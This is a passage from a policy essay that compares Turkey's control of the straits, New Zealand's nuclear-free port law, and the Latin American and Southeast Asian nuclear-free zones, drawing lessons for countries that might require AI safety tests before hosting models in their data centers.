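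Turkey has applied the rule against Ukraine and a NATO ally as well. In January 2024 it cited Article 19 to refuse passage to two minehunters that Britain had donated to the Ukrainian navy, according to The Maritime Executive's *Turkey Refuses to Let Two Royal Navy Minehunters Pass Through Bosporus*. Daily Sabah (2024) reports that Turkey told its allies the ships could not pass as long as the war continued.

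Turkey went beyond the treaty's text by asking countries outside the war not to send warships either. Pedrozo argues that an outright ban on them would exceed Article 19. Turkey could justify one only by claiming to be in imminent danger of war, and its good relations with both Russia and Ukraine would make that claim hard to believe. A presidential spokesman stopped short of a ban, saying that countries could ask for passage but "we do not prefer it". Other governments may also respect the informal wishes of a host that has clear authority over one matter, at least while they see some benefit in doing so.

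The restrictions were still in force in October 2026, and the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform reported that Turkey would keep them until the war ended. That month the Russian state outlet Vesti relayed a Turkish newspaper's claim that some NATO members were pressing Turkey to relax them. Vesti has an interest in showing NATO divided, but such pressure would be consistent with earlier American complaints. In *Regarding the 90th Anniversary of the Signing of the Convention* (2026), the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims to have applied the convention with "impartiality", and the refusals to both Russia and Britain support that claim.

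Turkey's control over the entrance to the Black Sea has not let it control the fighting there. Russia and Ukraine have both attacked merchant ships in the Black Sea, some of them Turkish-owned. Al-Monitor's *Turkey warns against further attacks by Russia, Ukraine on Black Sea vessels* (2026) reports that Turkey's defense minister warned both countries to stop on October 28, 2026. A host that tests a model before admitting it to a data center has similar trouble controlling what customers do with the model afterward.

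### New Zealand and the USS Buchanan

New Zealand had much less to withhold. The US Navy liked to visit its ports but did not need them, because it could use ports in Australia and many other countries. New Zealand and the United States had been allies since 1951 under the ANZUS treaty, which also included Australia.

A Labour government under David Lange took office in July 1984 with a promise to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered ships out of New Zealand. **Aotearoa-New Zealand’s Nuclear Prohibition Law** traces the policy to public anger over nuclear testing in the South Pacific and fear of nuclear war. Washington then asked to send the USS *Buchanan*, a conventionally powered destroyer. The ship could launch nuclear depth charges, and the American government would neither confirm nor deny that any were on board.

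The United States applied that policy to every ship, and it had reason to refuse exceptions. If it told New Zealand that one ship carried no nuclear weapons, its silence about the next would suggest that the next one did, and other allies might demand the same answer. New Zealand's officials thought the *Buchanan* probably carried no nuclear weapons, but the government wanted more certainty. In early February 1985 it refused the visit and suggested a type of frigate that could not carry nuclear weapons, but Washington declined.

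Japan had avoided this dispute by not asking whether American ships carried nuclear weapons. It had banned the weapons from its territory since the late 1960s, but a Japanese government panel found in 2010 that Tokyo had tacitly let ships carrying them use its ports. This avoided straining the alliance but left the Japanese public with a ban that nobody enforced. An AI safety condition would be about as weak if the host accepted a developer's word that a model was safe without checking.

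The United States canceled military exercises with New Zealand and cut back the intelligence it shared. In August 1986 it suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS. It imposed no trade sanctions, and Australia kept its defense ties with New Zealand. Washington had lost only a few port visits, so it probably responded so severely mainly because it worried that larger allies would copy the ban. A host should expect the same reaction if its safety test looks like a model for other countries, even if the test barely burdens the first provider.

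### The 1987 law and the return of American ships

Parliament turned the policy into law on June 8, 1987. Under section 9 of the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987* (NZLII, 1987), the prime minister may approve a foreign warship's entry only if "satisfied" that it will carry no nuclear explosive device. The prime minister must consider all relevant information and advice, including advice on New Zealand's security interests. Section 11 bans nuclear-powered ships outright. According to **New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone Disarmament and Arms Control Act**, the law formally ended the country's reliance on an ally's nuclear weapons for its defense.

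The word "satisfied" means that New Zealand can judge compliance from the evidence it can gather, so the visiting navy can keep its policy of silence. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Diplomatic Clearances for Aircraft and Vessels* (2026) says officials assess each vessel's capabilities, including any nuclear ones. A foreign government must apply at least six weeks ahead, according to the ministry's *Request of Diplomatic Clearance for Foreign Military State Aircraft and Vessel*.

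This method became easier after September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships. He did so because of the collapse of Soviet power, and New Zealand's ban had little to do with it. But from then on, a New Zealand prime minister could be confident, without asking, that an ordinary American destroyer carried no nuclear weapons.

An American warship still did not return for 25 years. In 2016 New Zealand invited foreign navies to celebrate its own navy's 75th anniversary, and Prime Minister John Key approved a visit by the destroyer USS *Sampson*, which arrived in November. By then military ties had largely recovered. New Zealand had not changed its law, and the United States had not promised to disclose what its ships carried.

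New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships applies to every country, so it would have kept out a nuclear-armed Soviet cruiser. In the 1980s, however, the navies that wanted to visit belonged mostly to New Zealand's allies, so the ban affected them almost exclusively. The law still excludes all American aircraft carriers and submarines, which are nuclear-powered, and would also exclude the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia plans to acquire.

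An AI host could use the approach in section 9 to deal with a developer's secrecy. A permit could require a minister to be satisfied that a model would not help a novice build a biological weapon, without specifying where the evidence must come from. If the minister were still unsure about a closed model after seeing the evidence, the host would have to decide whether to refuse it, as New Zealand had to decide with the *Buchanan*.

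### Latin America's treaty and the five nuclear powers

After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, several Latin American governments wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Alfonso García Robles led the negotiations for Mexico. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, bans its members from making, acquiring or testing nuclear weapons, and from letting another country station them on their territory. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined, although Cuba did not ratify until 2002.

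The treaty has two protocols for outside powers. Protocol I extends the ban to territories in the region that belong to the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands. Under Protocol II, countries with nuclear weapons promise to respect the ban, not to contribute to any breach of it, and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members.

| Nuclear power | Ratified Protocol II |
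|---|---|
| Britain | 1969 |
| United States | 1971 |
| France | 1974 |
| China | 1974 |
| Soviet Union | 1979 |

The Latin American states obtained a promise from China and France that the superpowers had not obtained through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither country joined until 1992. Mexico lobbied persistently for the promise, and China signed a few months after Mexico's president visited Beijing in 1973. The Soviet Union held out longest, complaining that the Latin American treaty did not bar ships carrying nuclear weapons from passing through the zone.

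The treaty does not mention transit, and the United States ratified Protocol II on the understanding that each member could still let nuclear-armed ships and aircraft through. None of the five powers kept nuclear weapons in an independent Latin American country by then, so the protocol mainly required them to continue what they were doing. The members gave up more, since they renounced nuclear weapons of their own and accepted IAEA inspections of their nuclear programs.

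Nobody inspects the nuclear powers under the protocol. During the Falklands War of 1982, some British warships sent to the South Atlantic carried nuclear depth charges. Britain confirmed this in 2003 and said it had not breached the treaty, because the weapons had not entered the islands' territorial waters. The Latin American states had no way to check where the weapons were during the war.

### Why Southeast Asia has had less success

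Ten Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia, signed a similar treaty in Bangkok in December 1995. It took effect in 1997. By mid-2025, none of the five nuclear powers had signed its protocol, although China and Russia had said they were ready to.

The Bangkok treaty requires more than Tlatelolco did. Its zone includes the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and cover busy shipping lanes. The protocol would bar the nuclear powers from using their nuclear weapons anywhere inside the zone, so an American submarine in those waters could not fire them at a target in another region. The zone also overlaps with areas of the South China Sea that China claims. The members arranged a signing ceremony in 2012 but postponed it after some of the nuclear powers attached reservations.

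If China and Russia signed the protocol alone, it would bind only one side of the present rivalry. The Southeast Asian states could welcome those signatures as pressure on Washington, but the United States might treat the zone as a Chinese project and take even longer to sign. Similarly, if a host got Alibaba to accept its safety test first, Microsoft might see the test as a Chinese project and delay accepting it.

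### What made some of the rules last

| Case | What the host withheld | How it judged compliance | What it paid | Were both sides bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | The only sea route from the Mediterranean | Advance notice and its own observation | Soviet pressure after 1945, complaints from allies | Yes, with looser limits for Black Sea navies |
| New Zealand | Port visits | Its officials' assessment of each ship | American security guarantee, exercises and some intelligence | On paper; mostly allies in practice |
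| Latin America | Sites for nuclear weapons | Inspection of members only | The option of having nuclear weapons | Yes, all five nuclear powers |
| Southeast Asia | Sites for nuclear weapons and use of nearby seas | Inspection of members only | The option of having nuclear weapons | No nuclear power had signed by mid-2025 |

Turkey benefited in 2022 from having an 86-year-old rule. It could tell Russia that the Montreux Convention required Turkey to close the straits, and it could give Britain the same answer two years later. If Turkey had made the rule after the invasion, each side would have seen it as a decision in favor of the other. New Zealand refused the *Buchanan* under a policy that was less than a year old and had no statute behind it, so the refusal looked like a judgment on one ally's ship. A host would do well to publish its test before any American or Chinese model is waiting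 for a permit.

Turkey can block any amendment to the Montreux Convention's limits on tonnage and length of stay. Such an amendment also needs the approval of three-quarters of the parties and three-quarters of the Black Sea parties. Since 1956 any party has been able to end the convention with two years' notice, but none has, perhaps because it would then have to negotiate a replacement with the same rivals. The United States, by contrast, can rewrite its chip rule without the Emirates' consent.

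The great powers' responses to the two nuclear-free zones depended largely on how much each zone would restrict them. They accepted the one that required little change in their behavior and stayed out of the one that would have restricted their submarines. For the same reason, the dispute with New Zealand became manageable once American surface ships no longer carried the banned weapons. This suggests that a host would find it easier to require a test many developers already run than to stop something a developer values, such as the release of its best model.

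New Zealand could bear its punishment because it faced no threat of invasion and kept exporting to the United States. Voters also supported the ban strongly enough that the main opposition party adopted it in 1990. Turkey had an army, fortified shores and, later, NATO membership. Malaysia is in a weaker position because it depends on the United States for both chips and export sales.

### Where data centers differ from straits and ports

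Warships that Turkey turns away have no other route from the Mediterranean into the Black Sea. Russia can bring some smaller ships from the Caspian Sea through its Volga-Don canal, but the cruisers that Turkey kept out in 2022 could not use it. A data center provider can build in another country if meeting the host's demand would cost more than moving. That makes the host's position closer to New Zealand's, whose refusal sent American ships to other ports without changing what they carried.

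The Latin American states closed their whole region to nuclear weapons, so no member could win favor by offering a site that its neighbor had refused. Countries that host data centers would find it harder to maintain common terms, because American companies very much want more data centers, whereas the nuclear powers had little wish to store weapons in Latin America.

New Zealand's refusal at least kept the *Buchanan* out, but if Malaysia refused to host a model, Malaysian users could still access it from data centers across the border.

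Countries that host data centers have one advantage over Turkey and New Zealand, which cannot board a foreign warship to see what it carries because warships are immune from local law. A commercial data center normally has no such immunity, so the host can send inspectors in.

A host may also need Washington's permission each time its data centers replace their chips. Turkey never depended on a foreign government in this way to maintain the Bosphorus.
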